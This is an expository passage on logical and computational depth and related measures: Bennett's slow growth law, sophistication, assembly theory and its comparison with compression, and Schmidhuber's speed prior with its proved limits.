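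Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, connect strong depth with a notion of depth for collections of sequences. They consider collections for which a program can gradually eliminate every non-member by listing beginnings that no member has. Such a collection is deep if the probability that a coin-flipping program produces the first $n$ bits of at least one member shrinks to zero at a computable rate as $n$ grows. Leonid Levin had shown, in effect, that one example is the set of all consistent ways to assign "true" or "false" to every statement of arithmetic while keeping the usual axioms true. Bienvenu and Porter prove that every member of a deep collection is strongly deep, which means that each of these assignments is strongly deep. They also show that some strongly deep sequences don't belong to any deep collection.

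They also prove that a program with access to endless coin flips has probability zero of producing any strongly deep sequence. If depth is required only for one fixed time limit, the probability is positive. Bennett also called a sequence *weakly deep* if no conversion with a computable time limit can produce it from a random sequence. Every strongly deep sequence is weakly deep, but some weakly deep sequences are not strongly deep. Replacing $K$ in the definition of strong depth with a variant designed for sequences, in which a program may keep extending its output, gives exactly weak depth.

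### Computational depth and average running time

*Computational depth* fixes the time limit and measures the gap in bits:

$$\mathrm{depth}^t(x) = K^t(x) - K(x).$$

The computational depth of $s$ is about 999,900 bits at $t = 2^{30}$ and zero at $t = 2^{40}$. Logical depth instead measures the time needed when the number of extra bits allowed in the program is fixed. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) shows how to convert between the two measures, with a small error in the number of bits.

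Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues introduced this simpler measure to explain why *sparse* sets, which have few members, and random sets share a property even though they seem to have little in common. If a fast program could solve all NP problems by consulting a set of either kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level, which most researchers think impossible. Both kinds of set are shallow, and the theorem extends to shallow sets in general.

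The measure also describes which problems are easy on average. Suppose that an input $x$ turns up with probability $2^{-K^t(x)}$, a time-limited version of the universal prior, and that an algorithm spends $2^{\mathrm{depth}^t(x)}$ steps on it. The average running time is then

$$\sum_x 2^{K^t(x)-K(x)} \cdot 2^{-K^t(x)} = \sum_x 2^{-K(x)} \le 1,$$

by Kraft's inequality. (The probabilities need not add up to 1, so this is an average only up to scale.) An algorithm can afford exponential time on deep inputs because fast processes rarely produce them. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only exception: an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average under this distribution if and only if its running time is at most exponential in $\mathrm{depth}^t(x) + \log|x|$, for a polynomial $t$.

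Ming Li and Paul Vitányi had found that any algorithm's average running time under the universal prior without a time limit is of the same order as its worst-case running time. That prior gives too much weight to inputs that are simple but take extremely long to produce. This is a clear argument for counting the time needed to produce an input when describing which problems a solver will meet.

### Depth for weaker observers

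Bennett's depth is uncomputable, so Doty and Moser looked for versions that refer only to feasible computation. They also wanted to prove that deep sequences exist, which had required unproved assumptions for some of the earlier polynomial-time measures. Finally, they wanted to keep Bennett's slow growth law, under which fast processes cannot turn shallow things into deep ones.

Their *finite-state depth* uses machines that read one bit at a time and have no memory beyond a fixed set of states. Let $D^k(x)$ be the length of the shortest input from which some machine with a $k$-bit description outputs $x$. A sequence is deep if, for some $\alpha > 0$ and every $k$, a larger bound $k'$ gives

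$$D^k - D^{k'} \ge \alpha n$$

for infinitely many of its initial segments, where $n$ is the segment's length. A bigger machine thus keeps finding regularities that a smaller one misses. Their *polynomial-time depth* replaces compression with prediction: a sequence is deep if predictors with more time do better. A version of the halting sequence with an exponential time limit is deep in this sense.

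These predictors must guess the $n$th bit without seeing the bits before it. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (Moser, 2010) aims to remove this limitation by using compressors that can read their input. It defines depth by comparing two groups of observers. A sequence is deep if every observer in the first group does worse on it than some observer in the second, by a specified margin. In Bennett's original definition, observers in the first group have computable time limits and those in the second have no time limits.

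Moser found a natural sequence that is deep when the first group contains linear-time compressors and the second contains polynomial-time ones. It records, for every string $x$, whether $Kt(x)$ is at least $|x| + \log|x|$, the threshold at which $x$ counts as random by Levin's measure. The sequence is deep even though each of these random strings is shallow, so in this setting a test for randomness is more useful than a supply of random bits.

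### Sophistication

Moshe Koppel, publishing in the same year as Bennett, wanted to separate the structure in a string from its noise. Semenov and colleagues trace the idea to talks Kolmogorov gave in 1973 and 1974. For example, one can describe a million tosses of a coin that lands heads two times in three in two parts. The first part, the model, gives the number of heads in about 20 bits. The second part, the noise, gives the sequence's position in the list of all sequences with that many heads, in about 918,000 bits.

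*Sophistication* is the length of the shortest model in a near-optimal description of this kind:

$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,d) = x \text{ for some } d,\ |p| + |d| \le K(x) + c\,\},$$

where $p$ must halt on every input $d$. Without that condition, $p$ could simply be a universal machine, and all the structure would move into $d$. Zeros and coin flips both have low sophistication. The string that records which programs shorter than $n$ bits halt has a $K$ of about $n$, as $n$ coin flips do, but almost all of it is structure.

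Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) prove in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that sophistication, which measures length, nearly coincides with depth, which measures time, after a change of scale. They replace a depth of $T$ steps with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least $T$ steps before halting. The result equals the sophistication, up to logarithmic terms in both the value and the significance level. This is partly because a universal machine with a time limit always halts, so it can serve as the model. The model then needs only enough bits to specify the limit, and the data part can be shortened by the same number of bits.

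Like depth, sophistication is unstable. For infinitely many strings, raising $c$ by a small multiple of $\log c$ lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length.

The change of scale also removes most of what Bennett set out to measure. A few dozen bits, or at most a few hundred, can specify either $2^{40}$ or $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps, so a string that takes eighteen minutes to compute and one that no physical computer could ever produce are about equally unsophisticated. High sophistication requires running times that outgrow every computable function. If a computer could simulate evolution from random events in, say, $2^{200}$ steps, the resulting genomes would almost certainly have next to no sophistication, however deep they were.

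## The slow growth law and inferring a long history, from 1988

Bennett's 1988 paper proved the *slow growth law*, which states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with small probability. The paper included the theorem because a deep genome would be poor evidence of a long past if a fast process could make deep strings out of shallow ones.

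### The law for finite strings

Suppose that $x$ has depth $d$ at significance level $b$. Then some program $p$ prints $x$ in $d$ steps and can be compressed by at most $b$ bits. Let $q$ be a program that turns $x$ into $y$ in $t$ steps. A combined program, made of a short fixed instruction followed by $p$ and then $q$, runs $p$, passes the result to $q$, and prints $y$ in about $d + t$ steps.

The combined program also cannot be very compressible. Because programs are prefix-free, anyone who has it can see where $p$ ends and cut $p$ out. A short description of the whole would therefore give a short description of $p$, which compresses by at most $b$ bits. The only other part of any length is $q$, so the whole compresses by at most $b + |q|$ bits plus a constant. At that level it counts as a plausible origin of $y$, which gives

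$$\mathrm{depth}_{\,b+|q|+c}(y) \;\le\; \mathrm{depth}_b(x) + t + c',$$

where the constants $c$ and $c'$ do not depend on $x$, $y$ or $q$.

The inequality has to include the length of $q$, because a million-bit program that contains the slow string $s$ verbatim turns any input into $s$ in about $2^{20}$ steps. The law allows this because it only limits the depth of $s$ at levels above a million bits. For a 500-bit $q$, the level shifts by only 500 bits plus the constant.

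A random process may use millions of coin flips, which make $q$ very long without making it suspicious. The probabilistic form of the law covers this case. Choose $q$ by flipping coins, and take any level $b'$ above $b$. The probability that $q$ turns $x$ into a string whose depth at level $b'$ exceeds $\mathrm{depth}_b(x) + t + c'$ is less than

$$2^{-(b'-b)+c}.$$

To prove this, let $Q$ be the set of programs $q$ that produce such an overly deep output, and let $\Pr(Q)$ be the probability that coin flips produce one of them. For each $q$ in $Q$, the combined program prints the output in less time than the output's depth at level $b'$, so by the definition of depth it must be compressible by more than $b'$ bits. Its weight under the universal prior is therefore at least about $2^{b'-|p|-|q|}$. Summed over $Q$, these weights total at least about $2^{b'-|p|} \cdot \Pr(Q)$. Every combined program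 contains $p$, so their total weight can exceed the weight of $p$ by at most a constant factor. By the coding theorem, the weight of $p$ is about $2^{-K(p)}$, which is at most about $2^{b-|p|}$. Comparing these lower and upper limits on the total weight gives the bound.

For example, suppose $x$ is a million coin flips with a depth of $2^{20}$ steps at a level of 20 bits, and a random process works on it for $2^{30}$ steps. Bennett estimates that the routines implicit in the proof are a few thousand bits long, so we can set $c$ to 3,000. The chance that the result is more than about $2^{30} + 2^{20}$ steps deep at a level of 5,000 bits is then below $2^{-1980}$.

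Adding the running times assumes a machine that takes almost no extra time to pass one program's output to the next. For simple machines in general, Bennett claims only that the law holds within the same margins of error that apply to a change of machine.

### A direct proof for infinite sequences

Bienvenu and Porter gave a shorter proof in 2024 for infinite sequences. Their theorem covers *truth-table reductions*. A truth-table reduction is a program that computes each bit of one sequence from finitely many bits of another, and that would finish computing each bit whatever sequence it was given. If such a program computes a strongly deep sequence from a sequence $Y$, then $Y$ is strongly deep too.

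The proof uses probabilities instead of program lengths. A sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable distribution $\mu$ on strings, the ratio $P(x)/\mu(x)$ grows without bound as $x$ runs through the sequence's initial segments. Let $F$ be the conversion, and let $\nu(z)$ be the total probability under $\mu$ of all the strings that $F$ converts to $z$. Bienvenu and Porter show that

$$\frac{P(F(x))}{\nu(F(x))} \;\le\; C \cdot \frac{P(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

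for some constant $C$. If the converted sequence is deep, the left side grows without bound, so the right side must as well. The inequality holds because multiplying the left side by $\mu(x)$ gives a function whose values add up to at most 1 and which a program can approximate from below. The universal prior is at least as large as any such function, up to a constant factor.

The law fails for programs that finish on the given sequence but might run forever on others. One such program computes the deep halting sequence from Chaitin's shallow $\Omega$. Doty and Moser, however, prove a slow growth law for their finite-state depth that applies to finite-state machines that convert a sequence without losing information.

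### From depth to history

Bennett treats the programs that print a string as rival explanations of how it arose. Every fast explanation of a deep string contains at least $b$ redundant bits, and each redundant bit halves the explanation's plausibility.

Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, imagine a walker in a forest who finds a million binary digits of pi carved into a tree trunk. Random carving would produce them with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so a short program, most likely run by a hoaxer, is a far better explanation. Because pi is quick to compute, the carving is evidence of a short program but not of a long computation.

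Suppose the carving is a string with a 100-bit program that takes $2^{40}$ steps, and the shortest faster program has 5,100 bits and takes $2^{20}$ steps. The fast program has $2^{-5000}$ times the slow one's weight. Even a walker who initially thought fast origins a trillion (about $2^{40}$) times more likely than slow ones should now favour the slow origin by about $2^{4960}$ to one. Penalizing running time also makes little difference. Levin's $Kt$ adds 40 bits to the slow program and 20 to the fast one, which narrows the gap from 5,000 bits to 4,980.

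If the gap were only 30 bits, the odds would still be a billion to one on this machine, but using a different machine could reverse them.

The inference also assumes that the universal prior gives roughly the right odds for physical origins. Bennett's reason is that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. This shows that the prior includes every process, but not that it weights them by how often they occur. When the gap is thousands of bits, the inference can hold despite large errors in those weights, though a large enough error would still invalidate it.

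The walker learns a number of steps, which can take very different lengths of time. A fast computer runs $2^{40}$ steps in eighteen minutes, but at a thousand steps a second they take 35 years. The number depends on whether the standard machine works serially or in parallel. This came up when Bennett presented a beer-can pull-tab found outside the conference hotel. He argued that the tab is so implausible without a long evolution behind it that it made the ground it lay on almost as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. Seth Lloyd, a physicist in the audience, asked whether the tab was really as complex as the civilisation. Bennett answered that on a parallel machine the civilisation is deeper only if it contains things that are not plausible by-products of a beer-can-producing society, because simulating the by-products takes no extra time. On a serial machine the difference in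 depth may be larger.

### Copies and fragments

Copying a deep object is fast, and by the slow growth law it can add little more than the copying time to the depth. Depth is therefore evidence of how long the pattern took to arise, not of when a particular copy was made. A fresh printout of $s$ has a depth of about $2^{40}$ even if it took only a second to print.

Bennett's biological example is a flask of sterile nutrient solution. Adding one bacterium barely changes the flask's free energy but greatly increases its depth. The bacterium's descendants then use up much of the free energy, while the depth hardly changes. Without the bacterium, the second law of thermodynamics would still allow the nutrient to turn into bacteria, because free energy would fall. Under the slow growth law, this is extremely unlikely to happen quickly.

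Some other measures of organisation fail this test. Bennett considered measuring organisation by the information that distant parts of an object share, which is large in an organism. But smashing a piece of glass with a hammer instantly creates a huge number of matching fracture surfaces, so two handfuls of the powder also share a great deal of information.

Splitting an object in two can also hide its depth. Take a million coin flips $r$, and let $y$ be the string that has a 1 wherever $r$ and $s$ differ. Separately, $r$ and $y$ look like coin flips and are shallow, but the pair is deep because comparing them gives $s$ quickly. An archaeologist who found only $y$ would have no evidence of the trillion-step computation.

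For a physical object, someone must also decide which bits describe it. Wiesner and Ladyman (2020), in *Measuring complexity*, consider the structure of a protein. A long program can print the positions of its electrons and nuclei verbatim, while a much shorter one can calculate them from quantum chemistry but takes far longer to run. The protein's real history goes back to the beginning of life, or of the universe, and they object that it has no well-defined starting point. Depth is measured from a fixed starting point, a blank machine with a program, but that point need not correspond to any date. If the program lists the protein's amino acids, its running time reflects the folding and not the evolution that selected them.

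### Noise and forgotten histories

Noise reduces the confidence of the inference before it reduces the depth. Suppose random errors flip one bit in a hundred of $s$. Listing the errors takes about 81,000 bits, which lengthens the slow explanation from 100 bits to about 81,100. If no fast program can predict $s$ even roughly, the fast explanation still takes about a million bits. The string is still $2^{40}$ steps deep, but only up to a significance level of about 919,000 bits instead of 999,900. If the errors flip one bit in ten, that level falls to about 531,000. If they flip half the bits, nothing of $s$ is left and the string is shallow.

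In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett uses this effect to explain why a closed system first gains depth and later loses it. At first its state preserves evidence of everything that has happened. After an extremely long time, so much of this evidence has decayed that a fast, nearly incompressible program can produce the state directly. Bennett contrasts the Sun with the solid Earth, which preserves many more details of its past. The ratio of hydrogen to helium in the Sun still indicates its age, but its hot, turbulent gas has probably erased nearly all traces of where past sunspots were.

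An object with a long history can therefore be shallow. A program that computes for a year and then prints a thousand zeros leaves no trace of its work, as Delahaye and Vidal point out. An old rock may contain isotopes that date it to billions of years ago, yet it is shallow if a computer can simulate its ageing quickly. Bodies stay deep for a while after death, then become shallow as they decay into water, carbon dioxide and other simple substances. Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed a different measure, *thermodynamic depth*, which is based on the entropy produced during an object's actual history and would be large for the rock. But calculating it requires knowing the history, so it cannot be used to infer one.

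*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised objects may be shallow too, if their organisation comes from a large amount of incompressible information rather than a long computation. Bennett would count much of that information as accident. If pseudorandom choices had replaced every chance event in the Earth's history, the resulting organisms would have a very low $K$ but about the same depth. Under either use of "organised", a shallow object is not evidence of a short history.

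### What anyone can establish about depth

A fast program for a string shows that the string is shallow if the program is also short. A 500-bit program cannot be compressed by more than 500 bits, so its running time is an upper limit on the string's depth at a level of 500 bits. A longer program may be highly compressible, so its speed alone does not show that the string is shallow. Knowing how a string was produced can also limit its likely depth. If a computer can simulate the process in $t$ steps, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the process produced anything much deeper than $t$.

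Confirming that a string is deep takes an exponential search, so the usual examples of depth are conjectures. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) cites the central column of a cellular automaton as an example because of the work needed to simulate it. That work is only an upper limit on the column's depth.

### Assembly theory

Nobody can compute the depth of a fossil or a molecule. *Assembly theory*, the best-known attempt to infer histories from real objects, instead uses a count that chemists can estimate in a laboratory. *Defining Pathway Assembly and Exploring Its Applications* (Murray, Marshall and Cronin, 2018) starts with a set of basic parts and a rule for joining two objects. The *assembly index* of an object is the smallest number of joins needed to build it, where anything already built can be reused.

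For strings of bits, the basic parts are 0 and 1. Doubling 0 six times produces 64 zeros. The string 01010101 takes three joins and 00011101 takes six, although both contain four zeros and four ones. Small defects can require more joins. For example, a string of 128 zeros takes seven joins, but a string of 127 takes ten.

The argument for inferring a history is based on chance. If every possible next join has a probability of at most $r$, then a particular path of $n$ joins has a probability of at most $r^n$. With $r = 1/2$ and 15 joins, that is at most one in 32,768. A single complicated object might have arisen by chance, but thousands of identical ones suggest that something selected or copied them. Copies therefore count as evidence here, although they add almost nothing in Bennett's theory.

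Murray and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in this argument. Many paths may lead to the same object, and a physical system may strongly favour some paths even without life. Chemical reactions do strongly favour some paths, so the argument alone is not enough to locate the boundary between living and non-living chemistry.

Researchers have to find that boundary by experiment. For molecules, the joins are chemical bonds, and researchers can estimate the index by mass spectrometry, among other techniques, without knowing the structure. According to *Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence of Life* (2026), the amino acids asparagine and tryptophan have indices of 7 and 12, and ATP, which carries energy in cells, has an index of 21. In the main experiment, researchers tested biological samples, meteorites, simple chemical mixtures and samples whose origin they did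 not know. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) reports that every molecule in the experiment with an index above 15, and with more than the roughly 10,000 copies needed for detection, came from life.

Like depth, the test works in only one direction, since asparagine and tryptophan are products of life but fall below the threshold. The threshold is empirical and comes from organic chemistry in water, so how well it would work on another planet depends on how much of the possible non-living chemistry the samples covered.

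Size is another possible explanation for the result. Murray and colleagues note that size is the clearest correlate of the index for randomly generated objects. SciTechDaily mentions earlier work by Hector Zenil, one of the theory's main critics, on separating organic from inorganic compounds by molecular length. If size separates the samples as well as the index does, the experiment gives little support to the theory behind the index.

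### Is the assembly index just compression?

Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues in Zenil's group made a broader objection in *Assembly Theory is a weak version of algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024). They argued that the methods of assembly theory are strictly equivalent to Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. These methods replace repeated passages with references to earlier ones. The group added that such compressors reproduce the theory's empirical results, and took the objection further in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant by Naive Statistical Algorithms* (2024).

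Supporters of the theory replied in *Assembly Theory and its Relationship with Computational Complexity* (2024) with examples where the index differs from two standard compression methods, Huffman coding and Lempel–Ziv–Welch. They also argued that the index is only one part of a theory about selection.

Later work supports a different link with compression. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) shows that a string's index equals the size of its smallest *straight-line program*, a list of instructions that each join two earlier pieces. Deciding whether a string has an index below a given number is therefore NP-complete. Bieniawski (2026) uses this result to answer the critics in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*. One Lempel–Ziv method needs 18 joins to build the string of 64 zeros, which can be built in six. It also gives 11 for one string and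 12 for its mirror image, although both have an index of 10.

These examples refute strict equivalence with that method. But a straight-line program is a compressed description, so the critics were right that the index belongs to the theory of compression. Bieniawski accepts that the index is a loose upper bound on $K$, and finds that other compressors estimate the index well. On ten sets of synthetic strings with known indices, the best compressor was off by 5.45% on average, and the Lempel–Ziv method by 35%.

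The examples do not settle the more practical objection, because a compressor can misjudge 64 zeros and still sort molecules correctly. Bieniawski cites a study of chemical samples in which the molecular index diverged from Lempel–Ziv–Welch, but this does not show which better detects life. Molecules also differ from strings in that two large molecules can join in many ways, and each way counts as one step however many bits it takes to specify.

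For strings, the link to compression lets us compare the index directly with depth. A list of $g$ joins takes at most about $2g\log_2 g$ bits to write down, and a computer can carry it out quickly. The slow string $s$ has no fast description much shorter than a million bits, so it needs at least about 33,000 joins. About 92,000 joins are enough for any string of a million bits, because we can build every block of up to 12 bits and then join the blocks.

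| String of a million bits | K | Depth at 5,000 bits | Assembly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | tens of bits | about $2^{20}$ | at most 24 |
| Coin flips | about a million bits | about $2^{20}$ | 33,000 to 92,000 |
| The slow string $s$ | 100 bits | $2^{40}$ | 33,000 to 92,000 |

Like $K^t$ with a modest time limit, the index is high for both coin flips and $s$, so it cannot identify which string came from a long computation. Considering the number of copies as well does not solve this. Someone could flip a million coins and print the result ten thousand times, which would give a high index and a high copy number but almost no depth. The copies would be good evidence of a printer, and of a long history behind the printer, but the string itself would contain no trace of that history.

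## Schmidhuber's speed prior and its proved limits, from 2002

Bennett left Solomonoff's prior unchanged and measured running time separately. Jürgen Schmidhuber instead built running time into the prior, first in a 2000 technical report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, and then in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He thought that ignoring running time conflicts with what people mean by "simple".

The new prior rests on the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than $t$ steps to compute should be at most proportional to $1/t$. Schmidhuber's lecture for a general audience, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, motivates this with the data on an ordinary computer. Most of it took microseconds to produce, some took seconds, a few files took hours and very few took days. This pattern supports some decline in probability with running time, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ or $1/t^2$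 would fit it about as well.

### FAST and GUESS

The postulate requires a standard way of computing everything, and Schmidhuber uses a procedure called FAST, which is Levin search without a target. It goes through the same phases, again giving shorter programs more steps, but it writes down every output and never stops. It therefore produces every computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to the same kind of constant factor. Listing all strings in order of length would not suffice, because a string of $n$ ones would appear only after about $2^n$ others.

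Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the probability:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \,\to_i\, x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The inner sum covers the programs whose output begins with $x$ by the end of phase $i$. The postulate holds because data that FAST has not produced after $k$ phases can get weight only from later phases, whose total probability is $2^{-k}$.

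A second procedure, GUESS, draws samples from the same prior:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes $i$ tosses, set a time limit of $2^i$ steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss a coin to choose the bit, and halve the time limit.
3. Stop when the number of steps exceeds the limit.

$S(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. Most runs end almost immediately, but the average running time is infinite. A limit of $2^i$ steps has probability $2^{-i}$, so each $i$ adds 1 to the average.

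GUESS also makes it easy to work out the weight of a single program. Suppose the program has $L$ bits and needs $T$ steps. The coin produces exactly those bits with probability $2^{-L}$. Reading them halves the time limit $L$ times, so the limit must start at $2^L \cdot T$ or more, which has a probability of about $2^{-L}/T$. Both things have to happen, so the program contributes about

$$2^{-L} \cdot \frac{2^{-L}}{T} = \frac{2^{-2L}}{T}.$$

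Each bit of program length is therefore penalized twice, because a coin toss has to produce it and because it halves the remaining time.

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, derived this formula from the phases of FAST and proposed a variant that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the time that $p$ takes to print $x$. A program's weight is now 2 to the power of minus its score in Levin's $Kt$.

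Filan and colleagues show that $S_{Kt}$ satisfies the postulate too, but only in a weaker form, which Schmidhuber (2003) also uses in *The New AI*. This form limits the probability of data that no program can compute within $t$ steps. A program that contains a million-bit string verbatim can print it in about $2^{20}$ steps, so for larger $t$ the weaker postulate does not restrict any million-bit string.

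$S_{Kt}$ violates the original postulate, which measures time by FAST. A short program that copies the rest of its input to its output gives all the million-bit strings together a weight of around $2^{-20}$ under $S_{Kt}$, reduced by a small constant factor for the copying instruction. FAST would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps to reach most of these strings, so their total weight under the original postulate can be only about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

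### How much speed is worth

The table gives the penalty (minus the base-2 logarithm of the weight) for each of four programs. The first and last programs print the slow string $s$.

| Program | Universal prior | $S$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits, $2^{40}$ steps | 100 | 240 | 140 |
| 100 bits, $2^{20}$ steps | 100 | 220 | 120 |
| 115 bits, $2^{20}$ steps | 115 | 250 | 135 |
| A million bits, $2^{20}$ steps | 1,000,000 | 2,000,020 | 1,000,020 |

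Both speed priors make the 100-bit program for $s$ about a million times less likely than an equally short program that takes $2^{20}$ steps. But $s$ is still more likely to have come from the slow program than from the verbatim one, by a factor of $2^{1{,}999{,}780}$ under $S$ and $2^{999{,}880}$ under $S_{Kt}$.

Schmidhuber's prior $S$ puts less weight on speed, relative to program length, than the variant $S_{Kt}$ does. Halving the running time makes up for one extra bit of program under $S_{Kt}$, but for only half a bit under $S$. If a string had both a 100-bit program that takes $2^{40}$ steps and a 115-bit program that takes $2^{20}$, the faster program would get 32 times the weight of the slower one under $S_{Kt}$, but only about a thousandth of its weight under $S$.

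Changing the machine does little harm, for the same reason as with $Kt$, although $S$ counts the length of a translator twice.

Schmidhuber also proved that as a sequence gets longer, programs that are much slower than the fastest one lose their share of the weight. Filan and colleagues proved the same for $S_{Kt}$. The shift can take a great deal of data. Suppose a 50-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps, and a 100-bit program prints them in $n$ steps. The faster program outweighs the slower one only after $2^{50}$ bits (about 140 terabytes) under $S_{Kt}$, and only after $2^{100}$ bits under $S$.

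*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) uses a speed prior to estimate whether someone who has stopped finding shorter descriptions of some data will find another. The speed prior is the most pessimistic of the three priors the paper compares, and in effect implies that the best description so far is final.

### What the priors learn to predict

Solomonoff's predictor is the benchmark for speed priors. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) reviews the proof that the predictor's probabilities converge quickly to the true ones for data from any computable source. Until 2016 nobody had a comparable result for a speed prior, except when the data came from a prior like Schmidhuber's. The table compares the results of Filan and colleagues with Solomonoff's. "Loss" is a number between 0 and 1 for each prediction, for example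 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

| | Universal prior | $S_{Kt}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on a polynomial-time sequence of $n$ bits | at most a constant | order $\log n$ | order $\log n$ |
| Extra loss on a random source, where the best possible loss is $\ell$ | order $\sqrt{\ell}$ | order $\log n + \sqrt{\ell \log n}$ | unknown |
| Time to approximate the prior on any $n$-bit string | no program can do it | at most doubly exponential, more than polynomial | at most exponential, more than polynomial |
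| The same on a polynomial-time sequence | no program can do it | at most exponential | polynomial |

The bound for $S_{Kt}$ on random sources applies if a program can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Solomonoff's bound covers every computable source, no matter how long its probabilities take to compute.

Suppose the sequence has no randomness and the predictor always guesses the next bit that has more weight. Each wrong guess at least halves the weight of the data so far, because the true bit had at most half the weight. But the weight can never fall below that of the program that produces the data, which under $S$ is about $2^{-2L}/T$. The predictor therefore makes at most about $2L + \log_2 T$ errors.

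On the slow string $s$, this comes to 240 errors in a million bits for $S$, 140 for $S_{Kt}$ and 100 for the universal prior. If a program prints a sequence in polynomial time, $\log_2 T$ grows like $\log n$, and so does the bound.

The two speed priors differ in how they treat random data. If a source $\mu$ produces $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$, a program can specify $x$ with about $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ bits, plus a constant number of bits to describe the source. The weight of $x$ under $S_{Kt}$ is then at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial in $n$, and the logarithm of that polynomial gives the $\log n$ in the table.

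$S$ counts length twice, so the same argument shows only that $S$ gives $x$ at least the *square* of $\mu(x)$, divided by a polynomial. For a million fair coin flips, this guarantee is a million bits worse than the one for $S_{Kt}$, and the resulting limit on the loss is no better than the trivial limit of one unit per prediction. Filan and colleagues suspect that $S$ does predict random sources less well, but nobody has proved it. For a coin that lands heads two times in three, squaring would change the odds from two to one to four to one.

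$S_{Kt}$ is therefore the better of the two predictors on the available evidence. It is nearly as accurate as Solomonoff's predictor on sources that are quick to compute, and its user doesn't have to choose a time limit. The predictor Vladimir Vovk described in 1989 runs in polynomial time, but its user must fix a polynomial in advance, and it can fail on sources that need a larger one.

### Why the speed prior is too slow to use

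To estimate $S(x)$, one can run the phases of FAST and add up the weights of the programs found so far. The phases after $k$ contribute at most $2^{-k}$, so one can stop once this is small compared with the total. The first $k$ phases take

$$2^{k+1}(k-1) + 2$$

steps, if FAST tries every bit string as a program.

Estimating the weight under $S$ takes far too long even for trivial data. Suppose a 30-bit program prints a million zeros in $2^{20}$ steps. This string's weight is about $2^{-80}$ or more, and 84 phases are enough to estimate it to within 10%. They take about $3 \cdot 10^{27}$ steps, or a hundred billion years at a billion steps a second. The slow string $s$ needs 244 phases, which take around $4 \cdot 10^{59}$ years.

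Predicting the next bit takes even longer, because it also requires the weight of the less likely continuation. Filan and colleagues bound this weight with a program that runs the original program for $n$ bits and then prints the opposite bit. Storing $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits in their code, and each of these bits counts twice in $S$, so the bound on the computing time grows by a factor of about $n^4$. The bound is still polynomial in $n$, which explains the last row of the table, but for a million bits the factor is $10^{24}$.

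$S_{Kt}$, the better predictor, is also much harder to compute. Its programs longer than $k$ bits may have a combined weight of up to $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks far more slowly than $2^{-k}$. To estimate the weight of $s$ to within 10%, the method of Filan and colleagues could need more than $2^{144}$ phases, and the last phase alone would take more than $2^{2^{144}}$ steps.

No algorithm can compute either prior quickly on all data. Suppose one could closely approximate $S_{Kt}$ in polynomial time. A program could then build a sequence by always printing the bit to which the approximation gives the lower probability. The program would run in polynomial time, so a predictor based on the approximation should make only about $\log n$ errors on its output. But that predictor would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction. A similar argument works for $S$.

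The argument applies to any predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence, whether or not it uses a speed prior. A large gap remains between the more-than-polynomial lower bound and the exponential or doubly exponential upper bounds, and Filan and colleagues could not close it.

Goldberg and colleagues describe a different time-limited version of Solomonoff's method that samples likely continuations of the data. An earlier procedure took time exponential in the data's computational depth, the gap between $K^t$ and $K$. Supplying the preceding data as advice reduces this to polynomial time for most strings and positions. Such a method can work for every source that generates data quickly only if one-way functions do not exist, because it could not predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator.

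Quantum computers would not speed up the calculation of a speed prior enough to make it practical. In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider a simplified speed prior that includes only programs of the same length as the data. For $n$ bits of data, a quantum method for counting solutions reduces the time from about $n^4 2^n$ to $n^4 2^{n/2}$, which still contains a factor of $2^{500{,}000}$ for a million bits. They also tried to achieve an exponential speed-up, but that approach fails when the weight to be estimated is as small as $2^{-n}$, because detecting something so improbable takes too many repetitions.

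### A pseudorandom universe

Schmidhuber applied the prior to the history of the whole universe, under two assumptions. The first is that a deterministic program computes everything that happens, as the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed in the 1960s. The second is that this program is sampled from the speed prior, or from a distribution that the speed prior covers up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes with limited resources and would therefore use FAST.

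It follows that nothing is truly random. If physicists cannot predict when a neutron will decay, it is because they have not yet found the pseudorandom generator behind it, which should be short and fast. The outcomes of measurements on distant particles should also contain hidden regularities. Schmidhuber predicted that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would need too much computation. The universe should also end before it gets many times older. The probability that it lasts $2^n$ times as long as it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$, provided its later states are about as quick to compute as its earlier ones.

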